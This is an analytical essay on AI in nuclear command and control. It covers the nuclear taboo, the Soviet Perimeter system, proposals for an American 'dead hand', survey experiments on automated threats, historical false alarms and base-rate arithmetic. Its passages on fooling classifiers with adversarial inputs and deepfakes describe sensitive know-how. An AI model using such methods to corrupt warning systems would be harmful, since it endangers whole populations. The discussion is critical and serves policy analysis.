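1. The taboo forbids nuclear use, except perhaps in an extreme case.
2. Judging whether a situation is that extreme case takes an agent who grasps the prohibition and can answer for the decision.
3. A machine is not such an agent.
4. So a machine must not decide.

Anyone who accepts the first three claims has good reason to accept the fourth, but none of the three is obvious.

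### An exception for someone to judge

Under the strictest version of the taboo, a leader never even considers nuclear use, so there is no extreme case to judge. A rule with no exceptions is the easiest kind to automate, and a machine could follow the rule "never fire first" at least as well as a person because it would not panic or want revenge. MacIntosh (2014), in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, defends autonomous weapons on similar grounds. He argues that law and morality resemble automata in their structure, and that engineers can design automata without biases and other failings.

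Human control matters more if a person might sometimes be right to launch, and nuclear-armed states claim that such cases exist. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) quotes Russia's 2014 military doctrine, which reserved the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons "when the very existence of the state is under threat". The 2000 doctrine had set a looser test, a large-scale attack in situations critical to national security. No instrument can measure either condition. A satellite can detect a rocket's heat, but whether an invasion threatens a state's existence depends on what the invader wants, what the defending army can still do and whether anyone is willing to negotiate.

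The case for a human judge is weaker when the condition for launch is a physical event. If a leader decides in advance to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on national territory, seismic and radiation sensors can do most of the checking. The case is therefore strongest against letting machines decide on first use. It appeals mainly to people who think first use could sometimes be justified, since those who hold the strictest form of the taboo object to any launch, whoever decides on it.

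### What a person adds to the decision

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, stresses answering for a decision, which is different from understanding a prohibition. He quotes a rule from a 1970s IBM training document that a computer must never make a management decision, because nobody can hold it accountable. Voters and courts can hold a president accountable in ordinary times, but after an all-out nuclear war there may be no voters, courts or president left. Accountability therefore has to work in advance, through a leader's expectation of having to justify the decision, and a computer has no such expectation.

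The people who build a launch system and switch it on can be held accountable for it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, point out that even a fully automatic system involves human choices, since someone has to design it, activate it and perhaps decline to override it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that nuclear use will always come down to politicians' decisions. Accountability alone therefore requires someone to answer for the system, but not a person at the moment of launch. But a president who activates a system in March has judged types of attack in the abstract. If a warning appears in June, nobody judges whether it is real or whether a launch would still serve any purpose.

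Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* suggests that an AI may not understand what Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev meant when they declared that a nuclear war cannot be won. A program that compares pressure readings with a threshold plainly does not. The answer is less clear for a modern language model, which can explain the sentence at length. Whether that amounts to understanding is a philosophical dispute, and governments will have to design their next command systems before they can settle it.

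O'Brien's more practical objection doesn't depend on that dispute. Computers beat the best human players at the board game Go, where both players can see every piece. In a war, adversaries feed false data to sensors and then destroy them, and O'Brien doubted in 2019 that a computer would cope with this any better than people do. AI systems have since become much better at handling messy information, so his doubt may not last. His point about accountability should last longer, because making a program more capable doesn't give it anything to lose.

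A human may also fail to meet the standard, so adding people to a launch chain doesn't necessarily add judgement. Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* begins with letters between the philosopher Günther Anders and Claude Eatherly, a former US Air Force pilot who felt immense guilt over his minor role in the Hiroshima bombing. Anders feared that technology could make people take part in terrible acts "unknowingly and indirectly, like screws in a machine". An officer who turns a key after checking a code is arguably in that position, because the check establishes that the order is authentic, not that it is right.

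Soviet engineers regarded human judgement as a weakness. Ryabikhin reports that the designers of the Soviet early-warning satellites first planned a visual channel so that operators could help assess the missile picture, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written the algorithm and kept testing it, while operators had less training and were subject to their emotions. Operators could still report separately that a warning looked like an error.

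The usual reply is the story of Stanislav Petrov, but it does little to support the moral claim that only someone who grasps the prohibition may decide. In September 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, took an alarm about American missiles for a computer error and did not pass it on. Parke (2023), a disarmament campaigner, says that in near-misses a human has all too often averted catastrophe by trusting their own judgement over a machine's information. But Petrov didn't need to think about the taboo to doubt the alarm. His case is good evidence that a person can be more reliable than a warning system, though better software might change that.

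### Accidents and retaliation

Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, uses "accidental" for a launch caused by a false alarm or misread warning data. In everyday speech the word also covers a weapon that goes off because of a fault, and the difference matters for the taboo.

If a nuclear weapon detonates because of a fault, nobody has used it. Somebody may have been negligent, but nobody has broken the taboo, because a moral prohibition applies to choices. Older taboos could often be broken unknowingly, as when Oedipus married his mother without knowing who she was. The nuclear taboo in Tannenwald's account slightly resembles these, since people expect something terrible to follow any violation, and an accidental explosion in a city would look like a violation to much of the world. But the taboo she describes is a belief that nuclear use is wrong, and such an accident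 might strengthen that belief.

A leader who fires on a false alarm breaks the rule against first use without meaning to, but has still chosen to fire. If a machine fires on a false alarm, nobody chooses at that moment, and the blame falls on the people who installed it knowing that sensors make mistakes. RAND, an American research organisation, treats a machine firing this way as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, along with an early-warning false alarm and a conventional conflict near Russia that escalates.

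Installing such a machine may be reckless, but recklessness doesn't obviously violate the taboo. The taboo Tannenwald describes forbids using nuclear weapons, and a state that keeps missiles ready to fire on warning has not used them. Deriving a rule against risky automation from the taboo requires a further principle, such as that people must take more care the worse the possible outcome is. Most people would accept that principle, but it favours whichever arrangement makes the fewest mistakes, even if that means using a machine.

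Automated retaliation after a real nuclear attack does not violate a taboo on first use. McGuire limits his claim to the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. Once they are flying, he told ChinaTalk, "all bets are off", and AI might be making many decisions, possibly including whether to use more of them. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council, described a future in which a president approves one strike option and autonomous systems then find their own targets. No American nuclear delivery system works that way now.

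People who oppose automated retaliation therefore need other grounds. They can appeal to the rule against killing civilians, which applies to retaliation too. They can also point out that the attack the machine detects may not be real, in which case its "retaliation" would be a first use, which the taboo forbids.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, known in the West as "Dead Hand", is the hardest real case for the argument because the Soviet Union built it only for retaliation and apparently left a person in the chain. It is meant to send a launch order to missiles in silos and on submarines if an attack destroys the ordinary command network. Russian officials have confirmed very little about it. According to Ryabikhin, the defence ministry's website describes an automated system for managing a massive retaliatory strike and dates its introduction to 1986. In 2011 the commander of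 Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, General Sergei Karakayev, said the system existed and was on combat duty.

Much of the remaining public detail comes from former officers and from journalists who interviewed them. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel, told Wired that Perimeter came online in 1985. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe the sequence, someone first has to activate the system, which then monitors radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it finds any, it checks whether the link to the leadership still works and, if not, transfers launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, writes that the bunker holds three duty officers. Command missiles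 would then broadcast launch codes from high above the country to the surviving missiles.

Sources disagree about whether Perimeter can bypass the officers in the bunker. Beudot writes that it orders a launch automatically or semi-automatically, depending on the setting. RAND describes a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That would be accurate even if an officer in the bunker made the decision. Ryabikhin treats the claim that the central software uses AI as unconfirmed. The Russian Defense Policy blog post *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* carries a Russian news report with a headline claiming that Perimeter has been modernised. The report is based on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired general.

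If Yarynich's version is right, Perimeter complies with the rule that a machine must not decide. Yet the officer in the bunker would know little beyond the machine's reports of explosions and silence from Moscow, and he might be unable to check them or consult anyone. The taboo would give him little guidance, because he would believe he was retaliating. He could still refuse because killing millions of Americans would save nobody. That would be the kind of moral judgement the argument requires, but it would rest on the wrongness of pointless killing with any weapon.

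Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely. It gave Soviet leaders a chance to wait out a first strike without losing the ability to retaliate, according to War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. Automated retaliation could therefore protect the taboo from one of the most likely accidental violations, provided the sensors are reliable and leaders rarely switch the system on.

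Unlike deterrence, this benefit does not depend on publicity. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy the world automatically but delays announcing it. A secret system of this kind cannot deter anyone, but it can still reassure the leaders who own it.

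### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States may need a similar system because its leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. They say new weapons are cutting the warning time well below the half-hour that a land-based missile allows. They quote an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles also reduce warning because they are hard to detect. An adversary that believed it could destroy the American command system before the president gave an order might be tempted to try.

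They consider three remedies besides an AI system. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as mobile missiles. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to Russia and China to put them under the same time pressure and push them towards arms control. The AI system would detect an attack, choose from responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry one out. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would determine the response from its own assessment of the threat. They also concede that AI has failed many times, and that no program can learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, the way a program learned Go.

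Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. In their War on the Rocks sequel five years later, Lowther and McGiffin insisted that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. During a real attack, the system in manual mode would show the president the response chosen for the closest scenario. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming strike to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a human would step in if they didn't.

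This is a serious answer to the claim that a machine cannot judge the extreme case, because under this scheme the president judges it, calmly and with advice. Today he would have only minutes and, as Lowther and McGiffin point out, no practice, since presidents don't take part in the exercises. But the president chooses only how to respond to a certain kind of attack. The machine still has to decide whether such an attack is happening, and in a false alarm it decides wrongly. Requiring several algorithms to agree helps only if they fail independently, and programs that receive the same misleading data may all fail together.

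O'Brien rejects the premise that the threat has changed so much. The Russian glide vehicle Avangard is slower than an ordinary missile over a long flight, so it leaves more warning time. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines could hit Washington, but they already could during the Cold War. He does want AI to sort intelligence, though he would not let software make the launch decision. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect the two until January 1963, after the missile crisis.

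He also identifies a dilemma in the design. Sensors and communications will start to fail early in any major war. A system that treats these failures as signs of an attack may fire by mistake, and one that tolerates them may do no better than the human commanders it replaces.

O'Brien's alternatives include mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and a "letter of last resort", which contains a leader's instructions and is opened by a submarine commander if the government appears to be gone. As in Lowther and McGiffin's scheme, the leader makes the moral choice in advance. However, a person reads the letter, and a submarine that is hard to find can take time to establish whether the country has really been destroyed. Lowther and McGiffin do not explain in any detail why submarines at sea would not be enough.

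### Threats with nobody to hold back

Perimeter and the American proposal both have a defensive purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use of automation, in which a state automates its weapons to make a threat more believable. They ran three survey experiments in Britain with a scenario set in 2030. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps the decision to launch, while in the other he announces that AI systems will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile or aircraft attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

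Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether they would support crossing it. They also rated the risk that Russia would launch by mistake. In the first study, each member of the public read one of the two versions. For the second study, the researchers removed the explicit statement that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, which made the contrast less stark. The members of parliament (MPs) read both revised versions, in random order, because there were so few of them.

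| Participants | Expected chance of nuclear use | Support for crossing the red line | Perceived risk of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher if automated | Lower if automated | Over 13 points higher if automated |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher if automated | No significant difference | Higher if automated |
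| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower if automated | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept the decision. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Automation did not make the public significantly more afraid of Russia in general, more supportive of military spending or more opposed to British nuclear disarmament, although the researchers had predicted all three effects.

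In discussing their results in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give two reasons why nuclear threats usually lack credibility. The target may be able to retaliate, and the taboo, "to the extent it exists", penalizes use. Both work by restraining a person. If NATO governments think that Putin would be reluctant to become the first leader since 1945 to use a nuclear weapon, they will discount his threat. They have no such reason to discount a threat that a computer would carry out, because a computer is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal", as Dan Reiter puts it in a line the paper quotes.

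This implies that the more firmly other governments believe the taboo restrains a leader, the more that leader could gain by handing the decision to a machine. It also suggests a case for human control that doesn't depend on whether machines understand anything. Because the taboo restrains people, it could still stop a leader from activating an automatic system, but once the system is active, the taboo can't stop a launch unless someone can still switch the system off. Automation removes the chance to reconsider when NATO aircraft actually take off, and any chance that an officer would refuse to carry out the order.

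The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Britain has nuclear weapons, so automating the Russian launch removes Putin's fear of retaliation as well as any moral reluctance. Nobody asked participants which they had in mind. A better test would use the same threat against a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, where Putin's fear of nuclear retaliation could not be participants' reason for discounting the threat.

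The MPs' answers are even harder to explain this way, because they became less willing to cross the red line without becoming more convinced that Russia would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, or that they may have expected voters to forgive a retreat from something so unprecedented. The sample was also small, and few MPs are nuclear experts.

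Participants knew from the story that the system was on. A real government would find this very hard to verify, since no state is likely to share the source code of its launch system. Leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions, so if automated threats work, they have a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a reasonable possibility of automation might make a target consider backing down. A leader could then gain part of the advantage by falsely claiming to have automated the launch. He would still make the decision himself, so the taboo could still restrain him.

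## Why an AI error costs more in nuclear operations

The taboo can restrain a leader who keeps control of the launch decision, but it is a much weaker check on one who launches first, wrongly believing it is retaliation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, interviewed 32 experts in response to a similar concern. NTI (2025) suggests that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" if AI makes the information people receive less reliable.

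### What an error makes people believe

Saltini traces mistaken escalation to failures in an AI system, weaknesses that someone can exploit, and misuse. An officer on duty may not know which of these has happened. At that moment, the error's effect on people's beliefs matters more than its cause. They may believe in an attack that is not happening, overlook a real one, misread an opponent's intentions, or choose from a misleading list of options. An adversary can deliberately cause any of these mistakes.

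A classifier can do well in tests and still raise a false alarm. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, Tamburrini (2023) concludes that people must verify the classifier's output, and points out that verification could use up the minutes the software was supposed to save.

If the United States missed an attack, it could lose its silo missiles and perhaps its president. But the mistake would not cause a nuclear war, because the attacker would already have started one. For a country whose submarines could still retaliate, acting on a false alarm is therefore usually worse. A country with a few missiles in known locations may judge differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident governments are that they could strike back, the less reason they have to take dangerous risks with AI.

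Errors about intentions are harder to catch than false reports of missiles in the air, which radar can disprove, because no sensor can show what a leader intends. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American use of AI for "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an opponent's missile launch and disable the missile on the ground. A false prediction could lead to a strike on a country that was not planning a launch.

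*Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) describes how two governments could misread each other even when both are right about what happened. Some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. One side might disable such a satellite to win a conventional battle, unaware of its nuclear role, and the other might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Software that had learned to treat a lost satellite as a sign of nuclear attack would make the same mistake faster.

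A list of options can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive machine-generated lists that neglect "creative, human-centered solutions". A list might accurately describe six feasible strikes but omit a telephone call to the other side, and an officer who checked its facts would find no error. Adding an accurately described option can also sway the choice, as the smaller strike did in the Iran survey.

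Attackers can deliberately corrupt a classifier's input in ways that people miss, because classifiers can rely on different features from the ones people notice. Tamburrini cites experiments in which barely noticeable changes to the input made programs mistake school buses for ostriches and a model turtle for a rifle. Avin and Amadae reported in 2019 that nobody had found a robust defence. They worry less about the core nuclear computers, which are better protected, than about the systems around them, such as relay satellites, the simulators that planners use to test strategies, and the news that officials read. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian summary of an article by Erin Dumbacher in Foreign Affairs, adds that a deepfake video could convince a leader that an attack is coming.

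An adversary can choose when to interfere, so an error rate measured in peacetime is a poor guide to the risk of interference. Few governments would want to convince a nuclear-armed rival that they were attacking it, because the rival might fire. They have a stronger motive to hide an attack, or to make the rival's officials less willing to respond, which is one of the scenarios Avin and Amadae describe. A third party that wants two of its enemies to fight is probably the actor most likely to fake a warning.

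### Five false alarms

People often cite five incidents in arguments about AI and nuclear war. These incidents are useful as evidence of how people behave when a warning is wrong, but all of them involved older technology, so we can't use them to estimate how often a modern classifier would fail.

| Date | What went wrong | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | An American radar in Greenland took echoes from the rising moon for missiles | Officers at NORAD and the radar station | Accounts range from "quickly" to 20 minutes |
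| 9 November 1979 | A simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live screens | Officers who checked the satellites and radars | 8 minutes |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A NORAD computer, probably because of a faulty chip, sent messages reporting missiles | Officers who saw that the sensors showed nothing | Minutes |
| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system took sunlight on clouds for five missile launches | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer | Minutes, though he could be certain only when nothing landed |
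| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile | Officers who followed its path | Minutes |

According to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the 1960 signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. That figure presumably measured how closely the echoes matched the pattern the computer was programmed to identify as missiles. It could not have measured the probability of a Soviet attack, because the designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon. A modern classifier's confidence score can mislead in the same way when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

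Retellings have added details to the story. A book quoted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* describes crews fuelling missiles and placing their fingers on buttons during a twenty-minute alert. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a senior NORAD officer named Slemon called off the alert after learning that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. This is plausible, since Khrushchev was attending the United Nations that autumn, but the source is a popular retelling. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a declassified official history, reports only that people soon understood the warning to be false.

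In 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this explanation, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. NORAD's commander said nobody could reproduce the failure (UPI, 2019). Staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but their superiors had refused for lack of money.

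Ten fighters took off, followed by the president's airborne command post, without the president. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, writes in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had heard that 2,200 missiles were coming and was a minute away from calling to wake Carter when he learned that other sensors showed nothing. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the number doesn't match the 1,400 missiles on the warning screens in a later collection from the National Security Archive. NORAD officers also told a senator that they had considered the warning very probably false almost from the start. Their account and Gates's could both be true, in which case the doubts in Colorado took several minutes to reach Brzezinski in Washington.

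NORAD's computers routinely sent messages reporting "000" missiles, and on 3 June 1980 some of the zeros turned into twos. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and silo missiles, received reports of 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after officers had dismissed the warning, and stayed up for hours. According to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written three days later, the computers produced almost identical data that day and some crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD could not get the chip to fail again, and when Carter read this he wrote an exclamation mark in the margin. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), which reconstructs the June events from the declassified papers, notes that the documents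 differ.

Peter Huessy, a defender of silo missiles, denies that these warnings nearly led to war, citing a Senate inquiry from the time in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*. He has a point, because the sensors contradicted the computers and nobody took an irreversible step. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in work summarised by the National Security Archive, that the outcome depended partly on timing. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that hour, or relations had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous.

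### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

US-Soviet relations were worse in September 1983. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Petrov doubted the warning because an American first strike would surely have involved far more than five missiles. He is popularly credited with saving the world. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, makes a careful-sounding version of this claim, arguing that procedure required Petrov to report the attack and that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had.

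That last step goes beyond the evidence. Petrov had no authority to launch, and a warning from him would have gone to generals and then to the political leadership. Nobody can know what they would have done, because they never had to decide. The reported missiles were about twenty minutes away, and Soviet ground radars could have looked for them before they arrived. Petrov said in later interviews that he had told headquarters the system was malfunctioning. This was valuable because it kept a false report of an attack away from frightened leaders at a very bad time, but he was not the last barrier against a launch.

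The 1995 incident differs from the others because the rocket was real. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. *AI In The Line Of Fire* lists the incident with those of 1979 and 1983 as historical close calls. But Yeltsin's remark does not show that he came close to ordering a strike. Activating the briefcase lets a president consult his commanders and does not launch missiles, and relations with the West were fairly good at the time. Better pattern recognition might not have helped much, because the radar had correctly detected a rocket and the crews were missing Norway's notice.

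### Whether disobedience has kept the peace

Orlando draws a general lesson from such cases in "Salvific User Error" (in the IISS journal *Survival*, 2026). According to a Russian news summary of the article by RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, he argues that people have prevented nuclear war by following common sense instead of their instructions. In his view, an operator's doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, even though they look like defects. AI lacks them, he says, and copes badly with situations its designers did not foresee. He would use AI to analyse intelligence and make equipment more reliable, but would keep it away from the launch decision.

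*Nuclear Weapons and AI*, by the campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, similarly credits people who disregarded protocol or did not complete orders to launch.

Most of the five alarms fit this thesis poorly. In 1979 and 1980 the officers followed their procedures by calling each other and comparing the warning with the sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1980) describe a smaller incident that March, when a new radar site under test matched a simulated target to a real one. NORAD convened a conference one minute after the test tape started, and its staff followed the directives exactly. Even the question about Khrushchev, if Slemon asked it, was part of his job. The incidents are better evidence for having independent sensors and giving people the time and permission to doubt than for disobedience.

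The question about Khrushchev illustrates what Orlando means by common sense. A radar computer could not have taken the Soviet leader's travel plans into account, because nobody had thought to connect the radar to them. A current language model with access to the news probably could, so this part of his case may weaken as the technology improves.

Departures from procedure can also do harm. In 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota skipped required checks, and the US Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country. None of the warheads exploded.

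A more basic objection is that we see only the crises that ended well. If an officer's hunch had once led to a launch, people would trust hunches much less. Such a disaster would be impossible to hide, so we can be confident that none has happened. But the record could reflect either good human judgement or mediocre judgement and good luck. It is also incomplete, because secrecy hides some incidents and dramatic ones attract more attention than routine ones. The public did not learn of a third American false alert, in May 1980, until 2012.

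This history is also a poor basis for comparing people with machines because every one of these alarms was false. A person or a program that dismissed every warning would have got all five right. To compare how well officers and software tell real attacks from false alarms, researchers would have to test both on simulated warnings of each kind, then count the attacks they missed and the false alarms they believed. William Perry, a former US defence secretary quoted in Bailey's *Stanislav Petrov*, drew a more balanced lesson from the 1983 alarm. He saw danger in relying on automated systems "that are susceptible to failure and human beings who are fallible".

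Orlando's argument also gives governments a reason to ignore his advice. He expects that some states will automate retaliation anyway, and that an attacker who suspects this will be more cautious. If he is right about the attacker, a state whose automation frightens its rivals gains some deterrence, but it also takes on the risk he warns about.

### How the costs compare

The danger of using AI near nuclear weapons depends on the task. Lin (2025) suggests that the risk is lower when the stakes are small, people have time to review the output and a clear way to judge it, and a failure stays isolated. A program that orders spare parts for bombers meets most of these conditions, while one the president relies on to know whether missiles are coming meets hardly any. The comparison with conventional war therefore applies mainly to warning and launch.

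The most obvious difference is the number of deaths. A mistaken conventional strike may kill everyone in a building. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945, and the warheads on today's American silo missiles are about twenty times as powerful. Commanders also have more chance to correct a conventional error. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) cites the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Commanders could change how they used the Patriots before the next aircraft flew past, but they cannot recall a nuclear missile after launch.

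Conventional war can move faster than nuclear operations. One military analysis of the 2026 war in Iran described a "90-second war" in which drones hunted for hidden launchers, according to AI Frontiers. Nuclear planners select most of their targets in peacetime and can check them for months. But time is short after a warning of attack, and AI Frontiers points out that leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days and later dropped them, whereas a president facing a missile warning would not have days to reconsider.

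Retaliation makes a nuclear mistake worse. If the United States fired at Russia on a false alarm, Russia would probably fire back, causing the attack that the computers had wrongly reported. Even preparing to fire can be dangerous. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and respond to it, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. A mistaken conventional strike can also provoke retaliation, but the victim can rarely destroy the attacker's cities within an hour.

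Commanders in a conventional campaign also have more chances to learn from errors. AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the Iran war. If AI had selected 10,000 targets and 1% of them were wrong (an invented percentage), there would have been 100 wrong strikes, with a grave toll if the buildings were occupied. But if commanders had investigated the first reports and fixed the fault after a week, they would have prevented about 75 of those strikes. After a nuclear launch on a false alarm, commanders may have no chance to fix the fault.

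Armies do not always take the chance to catch an AI system's errors. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, a system that six Israeli intelligence officers said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army approved the system for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check information.

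If the sample was representative, a 10% error rate over 37,000 names means 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the army did not strike everyone on the list. On this account, the campaign continued even though the error rate was known. Anwar Mhajne, writing in the same issue of Survival as Orlando, argues that AI in combat can hide human biases behind an appearance of neutrality and displace moral judgement. Conventional targeting errors have so far killed many people and false nuclear warnings have killed nobody, but one nuclear error could reverse that comparison in an hour.

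Nuclear forces can learn from false alarms that nobody acts on. After 1979, NORAD's staff became more careful about launching fighters and sent none up in June 1980. They also got a separate test computer, but only after the June alarms. But in March 1980 NORAD's commander assured his superiors that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition, and within three months a different fault caused another alarm. Sagan complains that officials tend to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual when the design of the whole system is at fault. Nor can anyone learn from a false alarm what a leader would do after a mistaken launch, when the other side was already responding.

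### After a mistaken strike

A launch on a false alarm would also end the record of non-use since 1945, even if the warhead fell in an empty desert. If an all-out war followed, the effect on the taboo would be a minor concern, but it would matter if the mistake stayed limited and other governments had to decide what it meant for them.

One view is that a nuclear strike caused by an AI error would weaken the norm against using nuclear weapons. If leaders hold back partly because nobody has used one for so long, as T. V. Paul's account of a tradition suggests, a single use would weaken that reason. The survey scenario in which North Korea struck first also supports this view. The collapse of the norm against bombing cities is a worrying precedent. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed London, apparently by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany was bombing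 London on purpose. Both sides had other reasons to bomb cities, so the mistake may only have hastened the collapse, but nobody restored the norm by pointing out that the first bombs had been an accident.

The opposite view is that horror at a nuclear attack would renew the norm. Revulsion at poison gas after the First World War helped produce the 1925 treaty against its use. Most people alive today have never seen news coverage of a nuclear attack, and seeing its effects could provoke similar revulsion. A moral prohibition can also survive being broken, as the prohibition on murder does every day, if people still condemn the act. By that reasoning, Tannenwald's taboo should be more durable than a tradition that depends on an unbroken record.

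A high death toll would probably make the case against nuclear weapons hard to ignore, but it would also create the strongest demand for revenge. A strike that killed few people might do more lasting damage to the taboo, because it would suggest that nuclear weapons are manageable. The effect on the taboo would also depend on whether the state that fired gained anything. If the mistake brought only disgrace and compensation payments, other leaders would have no reason to copy it.

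AI would make the event harder to interpret. A government that blamed its software might be telling the truth or covering up a deliberate strike. If others accepted the excuse too readily, a future leader could use it again. If they rejected it, they might punish an honest mistake as an act of war. To be believed, the government would have to open its warning records to outsiders at once, but important documents on the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 took about thirty years to reach the public.

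## How much error can be tolerated

Every system that can detect a nuclear attack can also report one that isn't happening, and nuclear-armed states have accepted that risk since the first missile-warning radars, despite the danger of a mistaken launch. How much error is tolerable depends on how rare real attacks are and how much a leader loses by waiting. But if the nuclear taboo is an absolute prohibition, it may rule out this kind of calculation.

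### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a warning system makes 100 million assessments, each a judgement on whether the latest sensor data show an attack. An attack is under way in 1 of every million assessments. The system detects 99% of real attacks, and when there is no attack it raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 assessments. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

The system will report 99 of the 100 real attacks, but it will also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms will be real, even though it gives the right answer 99.99% of the time. Quiet moments are so common that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. A program that always answered "no attack" would be right 99.9999% of the time, but it would be useless. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) warns that a long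 run of correct "no attack" results can convince operators that a system is more accurate than it is.

Adding a second sensor of the same quality and counting a warning only when both report it eliminates almost all false alarms, provided the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. The system then misses one more attack in every 100.

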